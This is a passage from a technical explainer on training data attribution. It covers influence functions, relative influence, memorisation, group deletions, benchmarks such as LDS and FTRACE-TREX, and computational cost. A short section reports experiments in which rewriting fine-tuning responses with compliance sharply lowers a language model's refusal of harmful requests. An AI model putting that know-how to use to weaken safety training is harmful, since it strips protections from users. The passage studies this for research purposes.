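| 3 | −0.438 | +0.313 | −0.063 | 0.375 |
| 4 | +1.469 | 0 | +0.735 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting patient 1 moves the line most, but it improves the prediction for A exactly as much as it worsens the prediction for B, so the mean error stays at 0.625. Deleting patient 4 raises the mean error by 0.735.

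### Averaging and cancellation

Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and influence functions are all linear in the target function, so the global score is the average of the local scores, as with SAGE. But averaging the local rankings doesn't necessarily give the global ranking. Patient 1 ranks second by absolute change for both A and B. He ranks first by mean absolute change, but ties for last by the absolute value of the mean change, because his effects on A and B cancel.

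How much the changes in error cancel depends on the validation set. If patient B's healing time were −3 instead of −2.5, deleting patient 1 would lower both errors by 0.75. His global score would then be −0.75, the largest of the five in absolute value, even though the training data and the line would be unchanged.

In real data, removing a group of training examples can also improve some predictions and worsen others. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied a model that predicts from a passage whether a chemical causes a disease. Its training labels came from labelling functions, simple rules that each gave many passages the same label, either positive or negative. Deleting the data from a rule that covered many passages changed the class balance, so the model improved on one class and got worse on the other.

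A similar pattern appeared in a task where crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. Workers whose examples improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others. A single score for a worker's contribution to overall accuracy would hide this, which matters if the buyer of the data only cares about one genre.

### Where influence functions misrank examples

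The factor 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ) appears in the exact formula because deleting an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. The influence function uses the curvature with the example still present, so it leaves this factor out. At x = 2, it therefore ranks patients 1 and 3 equally, with an estimated effect of 0.2 each, although deleting patient 1 moves the prediction by 0.5 and deleting patient 3 moves it by 0.25.

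For a query at x = 3, the influence function wrongly ranks patient 4 as the most influential, ahead of patient 1. It estimates effects of 0.5 in size for patient 4 and 0.4 for patient 1, but the actual effects are 0.714 and 1.0. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that influence functions can fail in this way to find the most influential example, even in linear regression, where many researchers had regarded them as accurate. This can happen even when the estimates correlate highly with the true effects, because the largest errors occur for examples with extreme leverage.

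The leverage scores of a training set add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is d/n. With two coefficients and 10,000 patients the missing factor hardly matters for most of them, but it can matter a lot when the model has about as many weights as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, put the factor back. For logistic regression, they multiply each influence estimate by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where

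$$h_i = \hat y_i (1 - \hat y_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i ,$$

ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the total loss. On five classification datasets of images, text and audio, they deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. The gap between the two kinds of estimate shrank when there were many more examples than weights, or when a strong penalty kept the weights small.

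The rescaled estimate for a single example comes from a Newton step, which moves the weights using the curvature that remains after the deletion. One Newton step is exact for least squares. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed its error for logistic regression on random Gaussian features. If we ignore logarithmic factors, the average distance between the Newton estimate and the retrained weights grows like kd/n² when k random examples are deleted, while the distance between the Newton and influence-function estimates grows like

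$$\frac{k^{3/2} d^{1/2} + k^{1/2} d^{3/2}}{n^2} .$$

For a single deletion, the second distance is larger by a factor of about √d. The proof assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √n, and Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the setting as a toy model.

Restoring the factor corrects the estimated movement of the line but not the estimated change in the error. The influence function estimates the change in squared error by multiplying the movement by the slope of the squared error at the current prediction. For patient 1, this gives −0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, a mean of −0.5, whereas the true mean change is zero. The estimate for B has the wrong sign because lowering B's prediction from −2 reduces the error only as far as −2.5, and the refitted line predicts −3.5. Patient 4's estimated mean change is smaller in size, at +0.4, so the influence function ranks patient 1 first for global importance.

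With the missing factor restored, patient 1's estimate becomes −1.25, which is even further from zero. Calculating the squared error at the corrected prediction, instead of extrapolating from its slope, solves the problem. Averaging is exact, but the global score will still be wrong if the errors in the local estimates don't cancel.

### Dividing by the effect on the whole model

A training example that moves the model a long way, as patient 1 does, can appear near the top of the local ranking for many different queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) looks for examples that matter for one particular prediction. It finds the training example that could change the loss on the query most when reweighted by any amount that moves the model's weights no further than a small distance δ.

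Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on training example zᵢ, and g_q for the gradient of the loss on the query. Up to a constant, the influence function is

$$I(z_i, q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

Changing the example's weight by ε moves the model's weights by ε‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖ and changes the query's loss by εI(zᵢ, q), ignoring the signs. The largest ε that the limit allows is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. The best example is therefore the one with the largest value of

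$$\frac{|I(z_i, q)|}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert} .$$

Without the absolute value, this is the θ-relative influence. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's loss instead of the distance that the weights move. The result is the ℓ-relative influence,

$$\frac{I(z_i, q)}{\sqrt{I(z_i, z_i)}} ,$$

which divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. For this version, Barshan and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the model's probabilities are accurate.

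The influence function compares the query's gradient with the change in the weights that a training example causes. It multiplies the lengths of these two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, so an outlier that causes a very large change in the weights can score highly even when the vectors are poorly aligned. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so dividing by the length of the weight change ranks the examples by the cosine alone.

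For the query at x = 2, the cosines have sizes of 0.80 for patient 4, 0.45 for patient 3 and 0.32 for patient 1. Patient 1 falls behind patient 3, with whom he was tied. Patient 5 has no cosine because his gradient is zero, but if his healing time were 2.01 instead of 2, his cosine would be 0.95 and he would rank first. In linear regression, the residual affects only the length of a patient's arrow and which way it points along its line. Ranking by relative influence therefore doesn't depend on how wrong a healing time is, and it places patients higher when their swelling is like the query's.

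Barshan and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images they found the five training images with the highest positive scores. With influence functions, these lists contained only 4,869 different training images, to whose correct labels the network gave a mean probability of 0.511. With relative influence, they contained 26,430 different images with a mean probability of 0.928. (The paper's table gives slightly different figures for the two versions: 26,381 and 26,550 images, with mean probabilities of 0.910 and 0.920.)

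They also deleted the top-ranked training image for each of 100 MNIST digits and retrained a logistic regression.

| How the deleted image was chosen | Mean change in the query's loss | Mean change in the weights | Mean change in losses over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
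| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes, so opposite changes don't cancel. The images selected using relative influence had about 80% of the local effect and less than a tenth of the global effect. The standard errors of the local effects are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the 20% reduction in local effect may be due to chance. The method also does more than search for similar pixels, since its lists on CIFAR-10 shared at most 5.6% of their images with lists of nearest neighbours.

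### Whether outliers are bad explanations

Barshan and colleagues argue that outliers and mislabelled examples are unsatisfying explanations for the person who receives a prediction. One of their models guesses the language of a surname. When they asked why it had classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Jugai". Relative influence returned names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov", which a reader can see at once are relevant. Getting the same few odd examples for every query might well reduce people's trust in the model.

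However, they didn't test this on users, and they say a large user study would be needed to settle it. An intuitive list can also make people trust a model more than they should. For example, the list of "kov" names leaves out the misclassified names, which are evidence of a weakness in the model.

They also acknowledge that someone debugging a model may want to see the outliers. Correcting a wrong label that affects hundreds of predictions fixes more than correcting one that affects a single prediction, so the overlap between the lists is useful to an engineer. The 4,869 images would be a reasonable place to start looking for errors.

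Relative influence still ranks some mislabelled examples highly. Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled copies of test images to the training data of a logistic regression that tells trucks from cars, and estimated how deleting each copy would affect the prediction for the original. Relative influence ranks examples lower if they affect many predictions without being closely aligned with the query. But in such a model, the copy's gradient lies along the same line as the query's, so its ℓ-relative influence has the largest possible size. Their concern was that ordinary influence functions underestimated the effect of deleting these copies, which makes poisoned data harder to detect. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual effect.

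Both methods measure how examples change the prediction or its loss, so they provide little information about an example that the model already fits perfectly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores examples by how much their removal increases the model's uncertainty about the query, so examples score highly for resolving uncertainty rather than for having noisy labels.

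Patient 5's point lies exactly on the line, so deleting him affects no prediction, and all his scores in the two tables are zero. But deleting him would raise the variance of the line's height at x = 2 from 0.6 to 1.5 times the variance of the noise in the healing times. Deleting patient 1 would raise it to only 0.7 times the noise variance, and deleting patient 4 to about 0.83 times. If a doctor asks which earlier patient supports the prediction at x = 2, patient 5 seems a better answer than patient 4.

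### Self-influence and memorisation

An example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example is its self-influence. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use it to define memorisation. If h is a classifier trained with algorithm 𝒜, the memorisation of training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) in dataset D is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \Pr_{h \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D \setminus z_i)}[h(x_i) = y_i] ,$$

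where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the classifier almost always gets the label right when the example is in the training set and almost never otherwise. To define the influence of one training example on a test example, they use the same difference with the test example's input and label.

The leave-one-out shortcut helps explain why influence functions can miss memorised examples. If a patient's leverage is 0.99 and his residual is 0.01 weeks, the line seems to fit him almost perfectly. A line fitted without him would miss him by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 week. The influence function leaves out the division by 1 − 0.99, so it underestimates his effect by a factor of 100. The memorised X-ray of a rare break poses much the same problem, although a neural network isn't a linear regression.

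Estimating memorisation by deleting one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained many networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. The results are therefore averages over subsets as well as over training runs.

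About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. So memorised examples as a group contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though those with scores near 1 included mislabelled and ambiguous images as well as unusual ones.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the probability of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those images depended on just one training image. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 0.4, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most of the others were different pictures that looked very similar.

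Each of these training images can matter a lot to one prediction but very little to overall accuracy. An image that raises the probability of a correct answer on one test image by 0.15, and does nothing else, raises accuracy on 10,000 test images by 0.0015 percentage points. But when Feldman and Zhang deleted all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. A global ranking of single images could easily put these training images near the bottom, and deleting the lowest-ranked images would then reduce accuracy on rare cases.

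Like a forgetting count, self-influence can't distinguish a wrong label from the only picture of a rare break. The two influence other examples differently, but the difference is visible only if the validation set includes a similar break.

Feldman and Zhang also retrained just the last layer of a network already trained on all the data. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had already memorised most of these images, so deleting an image only from the last layer's training data didn't undo its effect.

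### Deleting several examples together

Adding up single-example scores can also be misleading. Suppose someone enters patient 1 twice by mistake. The line fitted to the six records predicts 1.875 at x = 2. Deleting one copy raises this prediction by 0.125, to 2. Deleting both raises it by 0.625, to 2.5, whereas the scores for the two copies add up to only 0.25.

Hu and colleagues give the general formula. For c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, deleting all of them has

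$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times the effect of deleting one. This ratio is always greater than c, and it has no upper limit as h approaches 1/c. In the example with patient 1, c is 2 and h is 0.375. They call this effect amplification, and it can also occur among examples that are similar but not identical.

Deleting two examples together can also have a smaller effect than deleting one of them alone. In the original dataset, deleting patient 1 raises the prediction at x = 4 by 1.5 and deleting patient 3 raises it by 0.25, but deleting both raises it by only 1.43. So the two patients with the largest individual effects aren't necessarily the pair with the largest joint effect. Hu and colleagues recommend deleting one example, recalculating the scores and then choosing the next. This captures some of the interactions but takes more computation.

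Despite these problems, adding up influence scores works fairly well for ranking groups. Koh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they made 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, mostly out of similar examples so that the estimates would be as inaccurate as possible. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimated effects were often badly wrong in size, and usually too small.

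The estimates were consistently too small, except for groups whose deletion lowered the test loss. This fits the results for patients A and B. The loss curves upward, so extrapolating from its slope understates increases and overstates decreases.

Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why the correlation was so high. They built artificial datasets in which it was low, and others in which the estimated effect and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. The underestimate is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the deleted ones, so a ranking could place a hospital too low if it supplied all the X-rays of a rare break. Their experiments also covered only models with a single best set of weights.

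Effects can also cancel within a group. Deleting patients 1 and 4 together changes the prediction at x = 2 by only −0.071, because their separate effects are +0.5 and −0.571. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a total near zero can mean either that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. To tell these cases apart, the paper uses half the variance of the members' influence scores for the query. In its experiments, groups whose scores varied more tended to have less accurate totals.

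Choi and colleagues also use the differences within a group to improve the estimate. Their method sorts the group's examples into clusters, estimates how each cluster would move the weights, and adjusts the size of each movement for the curvature that the deletion removes. The method predicted changes in loss better than simple addition did for a logistic regression and two neural networks. They checked the predictions against the proximal Bregman response function, not against models retrained from scratch.

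## How attribution scores are tested

Looking at the top-ranked training examples is the easiest but an unreliable way to check an attribution method. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that two images can look alike without one having much influence on how a model handles the other. A better test compares the scores with something researchers can measure, such as a retrained model's output or a set of labels they deliberately changed. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

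### Leave-one-out correlation

In the leave-one-out test, researchers delete one training example at a time, retrain the model after each deletion, and correlate the resulting changes in a target function with the attribution scores. The test checks local importance if the target function is the loss on one query, and global importance if it is the mean loss on a validation set. Bae and colleagues used the local version and found near-zero correlations for networks retrained from their initial weights.

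Park and colleagues object that measuring the true effects takes too much computation for large models. A method's scores can also correlate perfectly with those effects and still be zero for each of the three identical X-rays in the earlier example, although the model needs at least one of them.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues argue that an attribution method is useful to the extent that it predicts what a model would do after training on different data. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures this for a query q in four steps:

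1. Draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, f(q; θ(Sⱼ)).
3. For each subset, add up the scores τᵢ of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the predictions and the outputs.

As a formula,

$$\text{LDS}(\tau, q) = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(q; \theta(S_j)) \big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{ \sum_{z_i \in S_j} \tau_i \Big\}_{j=1}^{m} \Big).$$

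If positive scores mean that an example helps, the output must be a quantity that rises as the model improves, such as the probability of the correct label.

Suppose six training X-rays, A to F, have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 for the broken wrist. An engineer trains four models, each on three of these X-rays.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "fracture" after training | Actual rank |
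|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 0.2 | 2 | 0.43 | 3 |
| B, D, E | 0.1 | 3 | 0.65 | 2 |
| C, E, F | −0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

Two subsets have swapped ranks, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. In practice, 100 to 500 models are enough for a reasonable estimate, and the same models can be reused for every query.

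The LDS doesn't measure whether the scores have the right size, or even the right sign. If we add 1 to every score in the example, each sum rises by 3 and the LDS stays at 0.8, but all six X-rays appear to help.

The LDS also favors some methods over others. Datamodels use a regression to predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets, which is almost exactly what the LDS tests. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an "oracle" that is usually too compute-intensive to use. Their own method, TRAK, approximates a network by a linear model in its gradients, applies the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and averages over several trained networks. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of about 0.36, well above influence functions and TracIn. Randomness in training lowers the maximum LDS any method can reach, and tuning a method's hyperparameters can raise its score.

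Researchers usually report the average LDS over many queries. This still tests local importance, because the correlation is calculated separately for each query. To test global importance, they would use the mean loss over the validation set as the output and calculate a single correlation. A method could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because the average LDS weights every query equally, while changes in the mean loss come mostly from the queries whose losses vary most between subsets.

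### Brittleness

A prediction is brittle if removing a few training examples would flip it. To test an attribution method, researchers delete the examples it ranks as most helpful for the current prediction, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction changes. They vary the number of deleted examples to find the smallest number that flips it. For a model that reads wrist X-rays, if deleting the top 20 training X-rays from one method's ranking flips a reading, but it takes the top 200 from another's, the first method has better identified the X-rays that matter for that reading. A different set of fewer than 20 might also flip the reading, since the test only tries sets from the top of each ranking.

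This test is local and checks only the top of the ranking. It also requires the top examples to have a combined effect, so a method that gives each of the three identical X-rays a score of zero could fail even if it predicts every leave-one-out effect perfectly.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK scores computed from 100 models identified brittle CIFAR-10 predictions about as well as datamodels computed from 50,000. This is surprising because the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26, even among training examples to which the datamodels gave non-zero weight. The corresponding correlations with datamodels were 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

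"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" reports a similar test for CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, the researchers deleted 400 training examples chosen by one method, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting TRAK's choices lowered the similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption by 0.36. Deleting the pair's nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and deleting TracIn's choices had no significant effect. The training examples that look most relevant to a prediction are therefore not always the ones it depends on.

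### Wrong labels and removal curves

Researchers can also flip some training labels and see how many of them a method finds. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays have flipped labels, inspecting 100 at random would find about 10 of them, while the 100 that a good method ranks lowest might include 60. Researchers usually score each example by its effect on validation accuracy, so the test mostly measures global importance. Some use self-influence instead, which needs no validation set.

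The advantage of this test is that the right answers are known without any retraining. But a method can pass without measuring influence, as the method that flagged uncertain labels did in Kwon and Zou's experiments. Park and colleagues call such tasks useful proxies but warn that the results may depend too much on the tasks' details.

A removal curve tests global importance more directly. Researchers delete the highest-valued training examples in stages, retrain after each one, and plot accuracy on data they did not use to compute the values. Accuracy should fall faster than under random deletion. If they start with the lowest-valued examples, it should fall more slowly or even rise. Ghorbani and Zou used this test in their experiments with UK Biobank patients.

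A steep drop in accuracy as the highest-valued examples are removed doesn't show that the individual values are right. If a method ranked every X-ray of a broken wrist above every X-ray of a healthy one, but ordered the X-rays within each class at random, enough deletions would still leave the model with no fractures to learn from, and its accuracy would collapse. Gains from using values to select data may not show that the individual values are right either.

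The tests can also rank methods differently. In Wang and Jia's experiments, Data Banzhaf was usually best, or tied for best, at choosing training examples, but on average worse than Data Shapley at finding flipped labels.

### Retrieving supporting documents

A common local test for language models is whether a method can find the training documents that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues built the FTRACE-TREX benchmark for this. It contains short texts labelled with the facts they express, and questions about the same facts. A researcher fine-tunes a language model on the texts and selects the questions that the model can answer only after fine-tuning. For each of these questions, the attribution method ranks the texts, and those that state the answer should come first. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across questions of 1 divided by the position of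 the first correct text. It is 1 if a correct text always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct text is always second.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK and TracIn with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, but it scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

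They then took 50 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, removed texts, and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and only 12% for the texts labelled as stating the facts. TRAK therefore did worse than BM25 on the retrieval test but better on the removal test.

The benchmark's labels may contain errors, but Park and colleagues doubt that these explain such a large gap. A model could also combine two texts, learning from one that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt. Or it could learn a pattern of wording, so that a text calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it answer that a person from Korea is "Korean". Park and colleagues conclude that finding a source that supports an answer is a different task from finding the data that caused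 it. This seems right, and BM25 may be the better tool for a journalist who needs a source to support a claim.

### Why keyword search wins on some benchmarks

BM25 also beat gradient methods on a benchmark by Chang and colleagues but did worse than those methods on another benchmark, DATE-LM. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* concludes that nobody can tell from these results why the rankings differ, because the benchmarks differ in training text, questions and tasks all at once. It therefore introduces a benchmark in which researchers can change one property at a time.

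In one test, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same invented value. The model can only have learned these functions from the documents, because the functions don't exist elsewhere. The researchers varied how many documents describe each function and added distractors, which are single lines that copy the question's wording but describe a different function. If N documents describe a function, an attribution method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

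| Method | 1 document per function | 50 documents per function | With distractors, average over all document counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC (approximate influence functions) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

BM25 does well because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents. The number of different functions affected the results less than repetition or distractors did.

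The study attributes much of the gradient methods' failure to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document of about 250 state the value, and averaging over all of them hides the signal. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The loss on the right is the negative log-odds. Its gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the usual loss, but without the factor 1 − p. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 therefore contributes only 1% as much under the usual loss as under the negative log-odds, even if that token contains the fact.

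The researchers tested a simple product of gradients with the log-odds loss, with an average of only the ten highest token scores in each document, and with both changes together. On a test with distractors and 50 documents per function, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, and to 1.00 with both. In a harder task, where the model had to learn invented sorting rules, the two changes raised EK-FAC's average from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

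These experiments are good evidence that dilution hurts gradient methods, but they don't explain the conflict between benchmarks, because BM25 did well in every setting. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, mention that DATE-LM's fact-tracing data include documents altered to make attribution harder. Perhaps the alterations remove some of the shared words that BM25 relies on.

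A method that estimates leave-one-out effects accurately could also get a low retrieval score. When 50 documents describe a function, removing any one of them may hardly affect the answer, so the method could rank them all low. Each distractor may also influence the answer, even though it describes another function, because it ends in the same value as the correct answer and the model learns the format of the question from it.

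The results on FTRACE-TREX are stronger evidence because they come from removing texts and retraining. When the most texts were removed, the log-odds loss increased the drop in accuracy for TRAK from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. However, TRAK's original 8% is far below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the method and the test.

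### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from a separate model, or shared words. They tested the methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, using 1,000 random documents for each combination.

Rank correlations between families of methods were low, and those between gradient methods and separate text representations were negligible. In a sample of results read by hand, BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, whereas the gradient method and some others grouped documents with similar behaviour, such as refusing an unsafe request or stating the model's knowledge cutoff date. This difference may partly explain the low correlations.

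They also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the second method's ranking from the difference in the first method's scores. Accuracy, which would be 0.5 by guessing, was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairings from different families to exceed 0.65 were between methods based on shared words and methods based on separate text representations.

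Simple gradient methods predicted the pairwise choices of influence functions well, even though the rank correlation between the two was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret such results to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents but disagree on the full ranking. They suggest this could explain why methods from different families often perform similarly on practical tasks.

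That interpretation is doubtful, because a full ranking consists of pairwise comparisons. Kendall's τ, one of the correlations they used, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The regression has one input and no intercept, so it can only keep or reverse the first method's order, separately for each query. Its accuracy on a query is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2. If τ is 0.5 for half the queries and −0.5 for the rest, the average correlation is zero but the accuracy is 0.75. High accuracy with negligible correlation therefore suggests that the methods agree on some queries and rank documents in nearly opposite orders on others. To substitute one method for the other, an engineer would need to know which queries' rankings to reverse.

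Two attribution methods that use the same approximation can make the same errors, so agreement between methods is not evidence that they are accurate. When two methods disagree strongly about the same target, at least one of them must be wrong about it.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influential training examples can be used to change a language model's behaviour. It mainly studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, such as those based on a false premise. The target function was the average log-probability of a suitable refusal over 300 questions, so the scores measured each example's global importance for that behaviour.

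Researchers used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the 1,600 examples with the most positive scores, the 1,600 with the most negative, and random sets of the same size. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses, and retrained the model with the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Replacing their responses with refusals worked much better. The largest model originally declined 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. Replacing the responses raised this to 59.7% for examples with positive scores, 63.3% for examples with negative scores, and 50.2% for random examples.

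They repeated the experiment on the largest model with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows their average results over five benchmarks of harmful or manipulative prompts, where a higher percentage is safer. Training on the unmodified data gave 80.5%.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
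| Double the weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Replace responses with refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Replace responses with compliance | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

Deleting the examples that supposedly encourage refusal did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight slightly reduced refusals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the influence scores.

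Rewriting had much larger effects, though choosing influential examples accounted for only part of them. Replacing the responses in randomly chosen examples with compliant ones lowered the average by 25.6 percentage points. Choosing the examples predicted to encourage refusal lowered it by a further 9.4 points, while choosing those predicted to discourage it made no difference compared with random choice. Replacing responses with refusals in the examples predicted to encourage refusal worsened the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 51.6% to 25.2%.

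Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can identify examples worth changing even when reweighting those examples has little effect. The abstention results support this, since rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in all four models. But influence functions estimate the effect of changing an example's weight, while rewriting changes its content. The success of rewriting therefore shows that the ranking finds examples related to the behaviour, but not that the predicted effects of reweighting are correct. The sign of a score seems especially uninformative, because rewriting examples from either end of the ranking made the models decline more often.

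### Which test should count

Park and colleagues argue that attribution scores are meant to predict what would happen with different training data, so the natural test is to change the data and check those predictions. The LDS measures this counterfactual accuracy as a single number, which researchers can calculate for images or text without choosing a particular application. Accurate scores can then support many applications, including finding brittle model predictions.

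Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents applies to the run that produced it, but an explanation of why certain documents helped could guide later runs on new text. They also point out that deleting a document, reweighting it and replacing a whole data mixture are different changes, so an accurate estimate for one doesn't justify another. Luo and colleagues' results illustrate this.

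One proposed test compares attribution-based rules with simpler selection methods, using the same total computation for each. A rule should not count as better if it improves one ability but causes unacceptable harm to safety or another ability. If a rule fails, retraining small models can help show whether the idea behind it was wrong or the influence estimates were inaccurate.

Counterfactual accuracy and usefulness for pretraining can each occur without the other. A method could predict the effect of every deletion from a finished run and still be a poor guide to what the model should learn next. A selection rule could also perform best in the comparison even if the attribution scores that inspired it were wrong. Matlin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a successful data change doesn't establish that the explanation behind it was right.

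The choice of test should therefore depend on how the scores will be used. For a developer choosing text for the next model, the comparison at equal computation is more relevant, and a high LDS is at best a reason to try the method. A patient asking why a classifier missed a fracture, or a publisher claiming a royalty on one generated article, needs to know what the model would have done with different data, and only a counterfactual test addresses that.

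## What attribution costs and how the cost is reduced

Leave-one-out scoring of n training examples requires n retrainings on top of the original run, and computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets. An influence function avoids retraining but requires the inverse Hessian. For a model with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries, and each of the n examples contributes to every entry, so computing it takes about np² operations. Inverting it takes about p³ more. *Scalability vs. Utility*, by Jia, Wu and colleagues, gives these three counts.

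| | 2,616 weights, 55,000 examples | 1 billion weights, 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55,000 retrainings | 1,000,000 retrainings |
| Exact Shapley values | About 10^16,557 models | About 10^301,030 models |
| Computing the Hessian (np²) | 3.8 × 10¹¹ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Inverting it (p³) | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Storing it, at 4 bytes a number | 27 megabytes | 4 million terabytes |

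A single graphics processor running 10¹³ operations a second can compute the small network's influence function in about 0.04 seconds. Leave-one-out would take 38 days if each training run took a minute. At that rate, exact Shapley values for only 20 examples would take two years, because each of the 1,048,576 subsets needs its own training run.

A cluster performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 32 years just to invert the large model's matrix, which would also be too large for it to store. To see how these requirements can be reduced, suppose the model has 60 layers, each a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

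### Ignoring some weights or some examples

One way to reduce p is to treat most of the weights as fixed. If the last layer of the wrist classifier has 2,000 weights, an influence function for that layer is about as small a calculation as the one in the table's first column, however large the rest of the network is. But it misses an example's effect on the earlier layers. Deng and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues' finding that scores from a single layer may not capture an example's whole influence. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, nearly all of the memorised images looked unmemorised, which suggests that the missed effect can be large.

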